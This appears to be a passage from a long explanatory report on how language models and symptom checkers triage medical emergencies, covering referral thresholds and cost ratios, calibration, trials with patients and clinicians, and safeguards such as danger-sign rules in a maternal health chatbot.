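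Stating a cost ratio in the prompt moved most of the capable models in the intended direction. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the stated ratios closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. The two Claude models also moved in the right direction, but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded when reasoning was off.

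The prompts made the task easier than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers describe the cost instruction as plain language of the kind a clinic might use, but in the prompt they printed, they list the two costs as numbers, tell the model it is trained in decision analysis and ask it to minimise expected cost. A strong response to that prompt does not show that a model would respond as well to an everyday instruction such as "better safe than sorry".

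An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), found steering less dependable. It tested four models on four diagnostic tasks in which a model could also defer its decision. Stated costs usually moved the models in the right direction, but GPT-5 moved away from the target in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

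A model's decisions are better evidence of how it weighs the two errors than its stated weighting is. In the same study, the cost ratios that models reported predicted only 24% to 60% of their choices, while the ratios estimated from their behaviour matched 61% to 82%.

### How much the threshold explains

Changing the threshold moves a model along its ROC curve, so catching more emergencies usually means more false alarms. But when GPT-5-mini was told that a miss was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies with no increase in unnecessary referrals. This suggests that its earlier decisions had not made full use of its own risk estimates.

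The researchers acknowledge that ChatGPT Health fell below the ROC curve of GPT-5-mini, the model it reportedly ran on. At the same false-alarm rate, GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught more emergencies than the product did, and no single weighting of missed emergencies against false alarms can close that gap. A typical smooth ROC curve with an area of 0.95 reaches a sensitivity of about 85% at a 10% false-alarm rate, whereas ChatGPT Health's sensitivity was 48%. If GPT-5-mini's curve had that shape, the threshold would not explain most of the shortfall, although a curve based on so few emergencies is a series of steps rather than a smooth line.

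The individual cases support the same conclusion. ChatGPT Health missed most of the asthma attacks but sent most of the patients with Bell's palsy to the emergency department. Those referrals make up over two-fifths of its false alarms. A model with one threshold would make both errors only if it rated a harmless facial paralysis as riskier than a dangerous asthma attack, which is itself a failure of recognition. The researchers suggest that the product may not have applied a single, consistent trade-off.

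Another result from their own study also counts against the explanation that models simply require too much certainty before referring. When no cost ratio was stated, the models' inferred priorities favoured safety moderately to strongly. GPT-5-mini, the model behind ChatGPT Health, was among those tested, so it did not generally require near-certainty when asked for a yes or no. The yes-or-no format may partly explain the difference from ChatGPT Health, because it removes the middle answer that the product gave in every case it missed. The product's hidden instructions, which OpenAI has not published, may also contribute.

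The high AUROCs also rest on the same four emergency vignettes, and the 512 non-emergencies come from 32 vignettes. If the variants of a vignette hardly differ, the AUROC depends on 4 × 32 = 128 comparisons, and the difference between 0.95 and 0.99 is about five comparisons. The main analysis omitted the cases where it was hardest to choose between hospital and a doctor's appointment, so many of the comparisons were between an asthma attack and something like a sore throat.

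A second analysis restored those cases and added the textbook emergencies, for a total of 1,248 variants. A case counted as an emergency if physicians had accepted the emergency department as a correct answer, which gave 640 emergency variants from 40 vignettes. AUROCs fell to between 0.88 and 0.94 for the models with high reasoning, and the lowest across all 18 configurations was 0.86. Prompting GPT-5-mini to prioritise safety raised the share of emergencies it caught by about 30%, with only slightly more unnecessary referrals.

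This wider set tests ranking better because it covers more illnesses and includes harder cases, but its sensitivity figures are harder to interpret. In 448 of the 640 "emergencies", physicians had also judged a doctor's appointment within 48 hours acceptable, so the analysis counts some acceptable advice as a miss.

### What the stated probabilities mean

The researchers recovered cost ratios from the models' decisions and stated probabilities, so the ratios show the real trade-off only if those probabilities are accurate. Most of the 18 configurations produced poorly calibrated probabilities. If a model stated a tenth of the true risk and referred patients above a stated 9%, its recovered ratio would be about 10:1, as though it treated a missed emergency as ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. But it would refer patients only when their true risk passed 90%, as though an unnecessary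 referral were about ten times as bad as a missed emergency.

In the earlier study, Yamin and colleagues checked whether errors in the probabilities changed the recovered ratios. Random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% changed the median ratio by no more than 2.5%. But random noise raises some estimates and lowers others, so this check cannot detect a model that understates every risk.

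A deeper problem is that the models had to estimate the probability that the patient "genuinely" needed emergency care, which already involves weighing the harm of a missed emergency against that of an unnecessary referral. For a chemotherapy patient with a fever, a model could reasonably answer 15% if it took the question to mean the chance of a dangerous infection, or 95% if it took it to mean the need for urgent assessment. Applying a cost ratio to the second number counts the harm of a miss twice. It would be cleaner to ask the models for the probability of a specific outcome, such as needing intensive treatment within a day.

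Some developers build models that return a probability for each possible action instead of prose, but these are not necessarily well calibrated either. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one such model, Jev, with four general-purpose language models on 135 test questions from CARE-Bench. Jev had the lowest Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the correct answers, but its score was only 18.7% better than that of a program that gave all four actions equal probability. Jev's confidence in its preferred action differed from how often that action was correct by about 23 percentage points on average.

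Jev also recognised only 3 of the 37 occasions on which it needed more information, so it almost never used Pauker and Kassirer's middle option of seeking more information before deciding. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) treats this failure to seek missing information as the main fault, rather than recognition or the threshold. Its example is a 41-year-old woman who tells a consumer triage tool only that she has had a headache since the day before. The tool interprets her message correctly but never asks whether the pain came on suddenly. On this view, a model needs to estimate risk from what a patient leaves out as well as what they say. The vignettes in the ChatGPT Health test supplied most of the decisive facts, so good ranking on them cannot show whether a model would have asked for those facts.

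### Recognition without action

Other researchers have looked inside models for a gap between recognising danger and acting on it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, 400 cases, of which 144 involved a hazard such as an overdose, a dangerous drug interaction or a heart emergency. The model's written replies flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45%), but a probe trained on its internal activity separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

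This covers many more kinds of danger than asthma and ketoacidosis, but the probe's score probably exaggerates what the model recognised. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only each case's source would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. A probe also learns from labelled examples, so it can pick up information the model never uses when it answers.

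Changing the two models' internal activity did not reliably correct their misses. The most successful of the four methods tested recovered 19 of Qwen's 79 missed hazards and lost 4 of its 65 correct detections. Another, applied to a model built around medical concepts, corrected 17 of 85 misses but made 25 of 47 correct answers wrong, about the same as random changes did. If the models missed hazards only because their threshold for referral was too strict, generally pushing them towards referral should have caught most of the misses while causing more false alarms. However, none of these methods directly adjusted a threshold, so their failure is weak evidence against that explanation.

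A competing explanation is the answer-format effect that Fraile Navarro and colleagues studied in other small models. Under either explanation, a model would detect the danger and still give the wrong advice. Researchers could distinguish the two by using the same cases and varying both the answer format and how harmful the prompt says a missed emergency is relative to an unnecessary referral.

### The same question about physicians

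Psychologists call this kind of analysis signal detection theory, and researchers have long used it to study people. Mohan, Rosengart and colleagues (2012), in *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage*, gave 30 written cases to 168 emergency physicians at hospitals without a major trauma centre. Half of the patients had injuries that called for a transfer to one. The typical physician delayed or missed the transfer of 80% of these patients, most often by ordering more scans first.

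Both faults contributed. The physicians were only moderately good at telling serious injuries from minor ones, and they also leaned towards keeping patients where they were. They differed widely in both respects, so training in recognising injuries would have helped some much more than others.

Thresholds measured on written or simulated cases may not carry over to real work. *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* (Mohan, Switzer and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians' decisions in an online simulation with their records of real patients. Among physicians who saw at least ten severely injured patients a year, the ability to tell severe from minor injuries carried over moderately well (a correlation of 0.46). The correlation for thresholds was 0.22, which could be due to chance. The 38 physicians with usable records are too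 few to rule out a real link, and the findings may not apply to language models. Even so, a cost ratio inferred from vignettes needs checking against the model's behaviour with real patients before anyone relies on it.

### Setting a threshold from local cases

A clinic can use a model with imperfectly calibrated probabilities if it can check the model against its own patients. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* describes a method in which clinicians first choose a cost ratio and review a sample of local cases to decide which were emergencies. The model then gives a probability for each case, and the clinic picks the threshold that would have produced the lowest total cost.

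The following invented example uses 200 reviewed cases, 20 of them emergencies, and a cost ratio of 5:1.

| Threshold | Emergencies missed | Unnecessary referrals | Total cost (5 × missed + unnecessary) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 11 | 3 | 58 |
| 17% | 7 | 8 | 43 |
| 8% | 3 | 18 | 33 |
| 4% | 2 | 45 | 55 |

The formula gives a threshold of 17% for this ratio, but this model understates risk, so 8% works better. The clinic can apply the 8% threshold outside the model, with a simple program that reads the stated probability, or put the equivalent ratio of 11.5:1 (92% divided by 8%) in the prompt. The external rule is safer because it does not depend on how well the model follows an instruction about the ratio, though it still depends on the model giving similar probabilities when asked again.

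The clinic must correct for any difference between the share of emergencies in the sample and the share among its patients. Emergencies make up 10% of the 200 invented cases, perhaps because the clinic deliberately collected them. If the true share is 1%, each non-emergency in the sample has to count 11 times as much. The total cost then rises to 213 at a threshold of 8%, compared with 88 at 30%, so 30% becomes the best of the four thresholds. The study's own optimal thresholds may also not suit a clinic with a different share of emergencies, because one in nine cases in its main analysis was an emergency.

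The study's false-alarm rates would also look very different among the general public. At the rate of one emergency per 1,000 users assumed earlier, a 12% false-alarm rate would mean about 120 unnecessary referrals for every emergency caught. The actual false-alarm rate should be lower, because many real users ask about minor matters that would never trigger a referral. But a service that considers a missed emergency ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral should accept at most ten more unnecessary referrals for each additional emergency it catches.

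Twenty emergencies are also too few to set a precise threshold, since one or two different answers could change which row of the table looks best. The clinic would need to repeat the exercise with new cases, and again whenever the developer changes the model.

*Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) describes a use for two thresholds in apps that ask patients a series of questions. The best of 16 decision models reached an AUROC of 0.87 for emergencies when it had only the patient's demographics, main complaints, risk factors and answers about warning signs. With an error margin of 5%, it could rule an emergency in or out for about half of users, and the app would keep questioning the rest. The same models were much weaker at full triage. On 10,000 real cases, the highest agreement with an existing triage algorithm was 56.1%, though this figure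 does not show whether the model or the algorithm was right when they disagreed.

### Who should choose the cost ratio?

The cost ratio reflects how people value different harms, so no calculation can supply it. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* argues that no single ratio is correct everywhere. A crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and a parent with a sick child at midnight may reasonably want different ones. The paper recommends that a system ask about priorities before giving advice, or apply a clearly stated default that favours safety.

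Few patients could answer if a chatbot asked them how many times worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral. Vickers and colleagues suggest a more natural question, which is how many people a doctor would be willing to test to find one case of disease. The equivalent for triage is how many people to send to hospital to find one emergency. An answer of 11 means accepting 10 unnecessary referrals for each emergency found, a ratio of 10:1. In their account, the doctor sets the threshold after talking with the patient, and a patient with young children may want a lower threshold for investigating a possible cancer than an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures.

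Triage also affects other patients, and professional bodies already make such choices for whole populations. According to Mohan and colleagues, the American College of Surgeons wants hospitals to transfer 95% of seriously injured patients to a trauma centre, even if up to half of the transferred patients turn out to have minor injuries. Clinicians and patients could agree on a similar published range for chatbots, and a service or an individual could adjust the referral threshold within it.

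Without such a choice, users get the model's default trade-off, which varied across the 18 configurations with both the model and the amount of reasoning. A company that switches to a cheaper model or cuts reasoning to save money could change how many emergencies its product misses without intending to.

A single ratio is also too crude to fit every patient. Missing a torn aorta is far worse than missing a mild case of appendicitis, and an unnecessary trip is a greater burden on someone who lives three hours from a hospital or has no insurance. A fuller calculation would multiply the harm of missing each dangerous illness by its probability and add up the results. But it would need a reliable probability for each illness, and the tested models often could not give a reliable probability even for the simple question of whether the patient needed emergency care.

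## What happens when real patients use the model?

In a randomized trial with 1,298 British adults, people who consulted a language model chose the right level of care no more often than people who used a search engine or any other source they liked. Studies in clinics and health apps have had more encouraging results, but they included few or no emergencies, so they cannot show how often a model's advice keeps someone with an emergency at home.

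### A trial with members of the public

Bean and colleagues recruited participants in 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website. Participants read up to two of the ten invented scenarios and answered as though the symptoms were their own. They chose a level of care and named the illnesses they based that choice on. Each group supplied 600 answers.

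In all three groups that used a model, fewer than 34.5% of answers named a relevant illness. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so a little under half of its answers did. The control group was also better at naming the serious illnesses that physicians had marked as red flags.

The groups that used a model chose the right level of care in at most 44.2% of answers, and none differed significantly from the control group. All four groups tended to underestimate urgency. People who used GPT-4o or Llama 3 chose slightly more urgent care than the control group did, but chance could explain the difference.

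The models may still have been useful. They were compared with a good alternative, since the NHS website gives plain advice on when to seek emergency care, and the trial did not include a group with nothing to consult. But participants seem to have misjudged how much a model had helped them. Those who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical questions, although their own answers were no better.

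### Where the information was lost

The models did far better when the researchers gave them the full scenarios. Searching the conversations for relevant illnesses shows how much was lost at each stage.

| Share that included a relevant illness | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's reply to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's side of the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
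| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Part of the first drop occurred because participants left out information. The researchers closely read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never added any symptoms. One person with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how severe it was or how often it occurred, all of which could have pointed to gallstones.

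People may also describe their symptoms less carefully to a machine. In an experiment reported by SciTechDaily, 500 people described an unusual headache or a flu-like illness, believing that either a chatbot or a doctor would read what they wrote. The descriptions meant for a chatbot were less useful for judging urgency, even when the writer really had the symptoms.

The models made mistakes of their own. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. Two others focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation with a British participant, the model recommended calling a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency line.

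The second drop, between the conversation and the final answer, was about as large. The models suggested an average of 2.21 illnesses per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. Some steered the conversation towards a harmless cause with questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" Others relied on the model's tone, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

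Accuracy fell much less for the level of care. The models on their own recommended the right level in only 56.3% of replies, so participants who passed on every fact and followed every recommendation would still often have chosen the wrong one. Better communication would therefore have improved diagnosis far more than triage.

In two conversations about bleeding around the brain, participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistent responses to very similar messages, but only the participant who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is the most important clue to this kind of bleed, so there was some reason for the different advice. Telling the other participant to lie down was still dangerous,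 because the three symptoms they both reported can also mean meningitis.

### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict this

Developers often support claims about medical ability with scores on licensing exams. Bean and colleagues tested the three models on 236 exam questions about the illnesses in their scenarios. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but a high score on an illness was a poor predictor of how well participants did with it. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. An exam question supplies the relevant facts in a few sentences and offers a short list of answers, so it does not test whether a model can get those facts from a patient or persuade the patient to act.

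Simulated patients should be a closer match to real patients, because they hold a conversation. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations and told it to use everyday language and not to invent symptoms. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant illness 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for human participants.

The simulated patients also varied far less than people do. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. On combinations where they scored 10 percentage points higher for level of care, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher, and for naming illnesses the two groups' scores were unrelated. One likely reason is that a language model playing a patient relays what is in its script, whereas a person forgets details or leaves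 them out as unimportant. Results from the simulated triage interviews of Zhu and colleagues may also not hold for real patients, although their simulated patients drew on real hospital records.

### How far the trial's results apply

The participants were not ill. Someone with crushing chest pain may describe it more vividly than a volunteer who has read about it, or may be too frightened to type a clear message. A volunteer paid £2.25 also has little reason to keep asking questions. But participants received a written list of their symptoms, while real patients have to notice symptoms for themselves.

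Only some of the ten scenarios were emergencies, including the brain bleed and a pulmonary embolism. The trial compared average accuracy across all ten, so it could not have measured a low rate of missed emergencies.

The models are also out of date. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether people using them would also do better. Newer models could help by asking more questions, but even a better model cannot make users mention a symptom they think is irrelevant or choose the right suggestion from several.

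*From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial by Kopka and colleagues in which a different kind of tool, a symptom checker, raised the public's accuracy in judging urgency from 53.2% to 64.5%. Participants who used it also recognised 29% more emergencies without under-triaging more cases overall. They changed their minds about urgency in 27% of cases, compared with 17% for people who used a general-purpose language model.

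A symptom checker selects the questions and ends with one recommendation, so it avoids two problems in the British trial, where users sent incomplete messages and had to choose between several suggestions. This may be why it helped, but a comparison of two whole products cannot isolate the cause.

### A Boston clinic with a doctor watching

Google has tested a conversational system called AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) on real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) invited people with urgent appointments at a large primary care practice in Boston to chat with AMIE up to five days beforehand. The system, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, asked about their symptoms and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. One hundred patients completed a chat, and 98 of them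 attended their appointment.

A physician watched every chat live and was required to stop it if the patient seemed at risk of harm, became seriously distressed by the chat or asked to end it. No chat was stopped, but with 100 patients, the true rate of such events could still be about 3%.

The study contained no emergencies, so it can't show whether AMIE would miss them. The clinic's triage staff had already decided that none of the patients needed emergency care, and no patient in the study was sent to an emergency department. The researchers acknowledge that AMIE's handling of emergencies with real patients "remains unstudied". They also excluded pregnant patients and anyone seeking help for a mental health problem.

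The watching physicians never stopped a conversation, but they intervened with remarks on three occasions, two of which concerned emergencies. In one, a physician asked further questions to rule out a dangerous condition, which the patient turned out not to have. In the other, a physician explained which changes should send the patient to hospital. Both are core triage tasks that nobody would have done for a patient alone at home. On the third occasion, a physician corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

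*The Lancet* published the study in October. Schaekermann (2026) announced it for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show any improvement over ordinary care. The evidence on relationships comes largely from interviews, in which doctors said that patients arrived better prepared. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* quotes a more careful conclusion from the researchers, that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". It also reports that a doctor rated one chat "somewhat harmful" because a possible cancer diagnosis had made the patient anxious.

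AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases, and its first suggestion was right in 55. These figures may slightly overstate its accuracy, because no test confirmed the diagnosis in 52 cases. The final diagnosis in those cases depended on a clinician's judgement, and the doctor at the appointment had usually received AMIE's list in advance. Accuracy tended to be higher in those cases than in the ones confirmed by a test.

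### Symptom checking in a Portuguese health network

Cotte and colleagues tracked what people did after getting advice, which most studies of triage tools do not do. They enrolled 1,470 adults who used Ada, a symptom checker, in the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private health network. Ada asked structured questions and was not built on a language model, so the results apply only indirectly to language models. Users stated their plans before and after the assessment. The researchers then checked CUF's records for two weeks and emailed people who had not visited.

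Three physicians judged that 29.8% of patients had an appropriate plan for care before the assessment and that 64.4% acted appropriately afterward. These figures exclude emergency department visits. In a slightly smaller group, the share with appropriate plans rose only from 30.0% to 35.3% after patients read Ada's report. Most of the improvement came later, after the app had shown them buttons for booking care, including quick video consultations with a primary care doctor. Convenient appointments may therefore have mattered more than the medical advice, and some people would have changed their plans anyway as their symptoms developed.

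The reassuring safety result comes from people who had planned to go to an emergency department. Of the 96 whose later behaviour is known, 37 went elsewhere or stayed at home. Physicians could judge 29 of these cases and thought 27 had not needed emergency care. Of the other two patients, one had pneumonia and the other a suspected broken wrist. Ada had recommended emergency care to both, but neither followed the advice.

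To find most missed emergencies, researchers need to look beyond people who already plan to go to hospital. The physicians rated 132 emergency department visits and judged 95 appropriate, 54 of them by people who had not originally planned to go. Ada had recommended emergency care before 39 of the 132 visits, of which 32 were appropriate, which apparently leaves 63 appropriate visits by people who had received less urgent advice.

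Not all of those 63 cases are misses. Some patients probably got worse in the two weeks after using Ada, and the study counted a visit as appropriate if it led to hospital tests or treatment, even when the symptoms alone had not justified the visit. But a study of missed emergencies would need to examine these cases one by one.

The study could not have reliably detected a rare miss. The app told people not to use Ada in an emergency. The researchers do not know what 749 of the 1,470 participants did after using Ada, and they could not assess the 50 who said they had managed at home, because those people had no medical notes. Private hospitals in Portugal ask for a large deposit before admission, so many seriously ill patients go to public hospitals, whose records CUF cannot see. A patient who stayed at home on Ada's advice and then collapsed could easily have been missing from the data.

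Surveys also lack a randomly assigned comparison group. AXA Health's *AXA Research Shows AI Is Driving People to Delay Care* reports that 59% of people who use AI for health questions have delayed seeking help after digital reassurance, compared with 23% of those who do not. But 59% of AI users had also sought unnecessary care, compared with 27% of non-users. People who worry about their health, or have more symptoms, may be more likely to use AI, delay care and seek unnecessary care. Only random assignment, as in the British trial, can separate the effect of the tool from differences between users and non-users.

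### Emergency departments and advice lines

Researchers have often tested models on real emergency patients' cases only after the visit was over. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested three chatbots on real conversations from emergency department triage. These are more realistic than invented vignettes because the patients spoke for themselves. However, the chatbots' answers did not affect anyone's care, and a study of non-critical triage is not designed to measure how often a model misses the sickest patients.

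Some services already let language models talk to patients, usually with a clinician available. Brodeur and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot on a health advice line run by the company Alan. A physician must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes. Hippocratic AI limits its agents to low-risk, non-diagnostic tasks, and the agents hand over to nurses when necessary. The researchers report that doctors have rarely needed to intervene in services of this kind. This is encouraging for ordinary conversations, but a count of interventions leaves out any errors the doctors missed.

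Measuring rare misses would take a much larger study. Showing a miss rate below 1% requires about 300 emergencies. If one user in 1,000 has an emergency, a study would have to follow about 300,000 users and find out what happened to nearly all of them, including those who never sought care. A study could use fewer people by recruiting those at higher risk, such as callers to an emergency line, while nurses make the real decisions in parallel.

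### When clinicians see the model's advice

Clinicians can correct a model's mistakes, but they can also adopt them. Suppose a nurse working alone recognises 80 of 100 emergencies, a model also flags 80, and their misses are independent. If the nurse acts on every concern, whether their own or flagged by the model, they miss four emergencies. If they instead drop a concern whenever the model doesn't flag the case, they miss 36, compared with 20 when working alone. In practice, the misses will often overlap, because both can miss an emergency in a patient who looks well.

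Experiments show that people often fail to use good advice from AI. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists who had help from AI read chest X-rays no better than those without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone. In another study they cite, physicians with a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than those without one, and the model alone again did better. Like the members of the public in the British trial, these doctors seem to have rejected or overlooked correct suggestions.

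Results from American emergency departments are better. Cotte and colleagues cite a study by Taylor and colleagues in which a triage tool for staff was associated with faster care and an increase in the detection of critical illness from 78.8% to 83.1%. The share of critically ill patients who went unrecognised fell by about a fifth. The tool used an older form of machine learning rather than a language model, so it produced a risk estimate without a persuasive explanation.

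These studies provide less evidence that clinicians adopt a language model's errors. In the Boston clinic, doctors who had read AMIE's summary said in 57% of 44 cases that it had definitely or probably changed what they did. The survey did not establish whether the changes were for the better. Several of the supervising physicians warned about overreliance and anchoring, which means fixing on an early suggestion and giving too little weight to later evidence. A doctor who reads a list of likely diagnoses before meeting the patient is at risk of anchoring.

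Clinicians also have to read the advice before they can correct it, so a service that relies on their review has no safeguard when they don't. In 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors returned, they reported not having had a chance to look at AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment.

Showing clinicians the model's reasoning may not help them spot its mistakes. Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE grew more confident as a conversation went on, whether or not it was right, and that its confidence did not predict its accuracy. They conclude that giving doctors its reasoning is unlikely to improve their diagnoses. A direct test of how much clinicians rely on the model would record each clinician's own decision first, then show them advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong, and count how often they change a right answer to a wrong one. For triage, the most important version would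 use falsely reassuring advice about emergencies, in simulated cases so that no patient could be harmed.

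## What reduces missed emergencies, and what do regulators require?

A chatbot can use fixed rules to check for danger signs before its language model writes a reply. In a test, a maternal health assistant built this way for India escalated 43 of 45 immediate emergencies but only 35 of 45 cases that needed same-day care. European and American law both treat emergency triage more strictly than many other medical uses of software, but neither clearly requires a general chatbot to pass a triage test before release.

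### Five safeguards

| Safeguard | How it works | An emergency it can still miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Danger-sign rules | Certain words trigger a fixed message in place of the model's reply | One that the user describes in unexpected words |
| Follow-up questions | The chatbot asks for facts the user left out | One that the model underrates even with all the facts |
| Return advice | The reply names changes that should send the user to hospital | One that worsens too fast for the user to act |
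| Human review | A clinician checks doubtful cases | One that the system did not mark as doubtful |
| Monitoring after release | The developer looks for harm among real users | The first cases, and any that nobody reports |

Of the five measures, only danger-sign rules can override a model in real time without a clinician. They are also easy to inspect, because the same words always produce the same result.

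### A maternal health assistant

Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, describe an assistant for a WhatsApp service that sends weekly advice to pregnant women in India. Its users write in English, Hindi and Assamese, often in a few vague words, and many have trouble reaching a clinic. The assistant does not diagnose. GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, writes its ordinary answers from a collection of vetted guidelines, but each message first goes through these steps:

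1. The system works out whether the message concerns a pregnancy, a mother after birth or a newborn. If it finds no clue, it assumes a pregnancy.
2. It searches for phrases in six emergency categories: suicidal thoughts, domestic violence, heavy bleeding, seizures, chest pain or breathlessness, and signs of dangerously high blood pressure. Four more categories call for care the same day, including reduced movement of the baby and an infected wound.
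3. If no phrase matches, a small program compares the meaning of the message with 22 descriptions of emergencies. A similarity score above 0.50 counts as an emergency, and one above 0.30 as a same-day case.
4. A match produces a message that experts wrote in advance. Without one, GPT-4-Turbo answers, and it can still tell the user to seek urgent care.

Fixed rules also repeat any mistake they contain in every case they cover. The published policy treats a severe headache with changes in vision as an emergency during pregnancy, because it can signal pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. After birth, the policy calls only for same-day care for these symptoms. Pre-eclampsia can also begin after birth, so the lower urgency is debatable, but the policy would assign it to every new mother with these symptoms.

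Another rule ignores a danger sign if a word such as "not" or "no" appears in the 50 characters before it, so "no heavy bleeding" doesn't set off an alarm. As the paper describes it, the rule would also ignore the heavy bleeding in "I have not slept because of heavy bleeding", although the comparison of meanings might still catch that message.

### What the assistant caught and missed

The project's partners wrote 150 patient profiles with the correct response to each, and the researchers turned the profiles into messages like those real users send.

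| Correct response | Cases | Escalated | Not escalated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency care now | 45 | 43 (95.6%) | 2 |
| Care the same day | 45 | 35 (77.8%) | 10 |
| Ordinary answer | 60 | 9 (15.0%) | 51 |

The paper's headline figure of 86.7% combines the first two rows. Ten of the 12 misses were same-day cases, which Jha and colleagues describe as clinically ambiguous. Missing these cases can still be dangerous, because they include problems such as a baby moving less than usual, which can mean the baby is short of oxygen.

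The 95.6% is less reassuring than it looks because it counts any escalation as a success. An immediate emergency that received the same-day message would count as caught. The lenient score in the Nigerian fever benchmark hid delays in the same way. With only 45 immediate emergencies, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 15%. The score also combines escalations by the rules and by GPT-4-Turbo, so it does not show how many emergencies the rules caught alone.

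The researchers also ran the system on 781 questions from real users. It replied to 17 with a fixed message, and three maternal health experts checked all 17. The four emergency messages were all correct. The other 13 were refusals to answer. Two of these were wrong, including one sent to a user whose vague description of pain the experts considered a potential crisis. The paper reports no false negatives for emergency escalation, which seems inconsistent with that refusal. This check also could not find emergencies among the other 764 questions, because it covered only those that triggered a message. In a separate check of 59 ordinary answers, the experts found no serious safety problem, a result compatible with a true rate of up to 6.1%.

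Gemini Pro scored how well different versions of the assistant flagged emergencies in the 781 questions, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst). The average was 1.22 without the triage step and 1.12 with it. If the step changed only 17 replies, it accounts for less than half of that improvement, even if all 17 went from 3 to 1. The rest probably came from other differences between the versions or from chance.

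False alarms also cause harm, and Jha and colleagues mention anxiety, needless visits and extra work for clinics. For these users, a visit can mean a long and expensive journey. A 15% false-alarm rate would have produced more than 100 needless escalations among the 781 real questions. The system escalated only four, so the non-emergencies in the test were evidently much harder to tell from emergencies than most real questions are.

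The expert messages existed only in English when the researchers ran the comparison, so a woman who described heavy bleeding in Hindi could have received emergency instructions in a language she did not read. The researchers recommend translating the messages before wider use. Their partners have since begun a small pilot, which should show whether women follow the advice.

### Questions, warnings and review

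Follow-up questions have some indirect support from the randomized trial in which a symptom checker improved the public's judgement of urgency. They help only when the problem is a missing fact. That was not the problem with ChatGPT Health's asthma patient, but it was in one of the maternal assistant's two most serious factual errors, when the assistant reassured a user about her stage of pregnancy without knowing how many weeks pregnant she was. A developer could combine follow-up questions with fixed rules by having the chatbot always ask about the danger signs of a given complaint, such as whether a headache came on suddenly, and applying a fixed rule to the answer.

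Return advice is easy to add, and several of the ketoacidosis replies included it. The ChatGPT Health test counted a C as a C whatever warnings came with it. That was reasonable for a patient who already needed a hospital, because a patient told to watch for vomiting may stay at home until it starts. Return advice is more useful when waiting is reasonable but uncertain. An experiment could measure its value by giving volunteers the same recommendation with and without it, then describing worsening symptoms and asking what they would do.

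It is hard to choose which cases to send to a clinician for review, because a model's stated confidence is a poor guide. A service could instead send every case in which the model's repeated answers disagree or a danger-sign rule nearly matches. The number of cases is also an obstacle. If 300 million people a week asked a chatbot health questions and 1% were referred for a five-minute review, the reviews would take 250,000 hours a week, or the time of 6,250 full-time clinicians. Review is therefore much more practical for a clinic or an advice line than for a free global chatbot.

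Monitoring can reveal that a new version has become less safe, but the most important failures are hard to detect because a developer sees only that a user stopped writing, which could mean that the user recovered, went to hospital or died. Developers could find some of these failures by messaging everyone the chatbot advised to wait a day after that advice. However, even the researchers in the Portuguese study lost track of about half of their participants.

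### What OpenAI has changed

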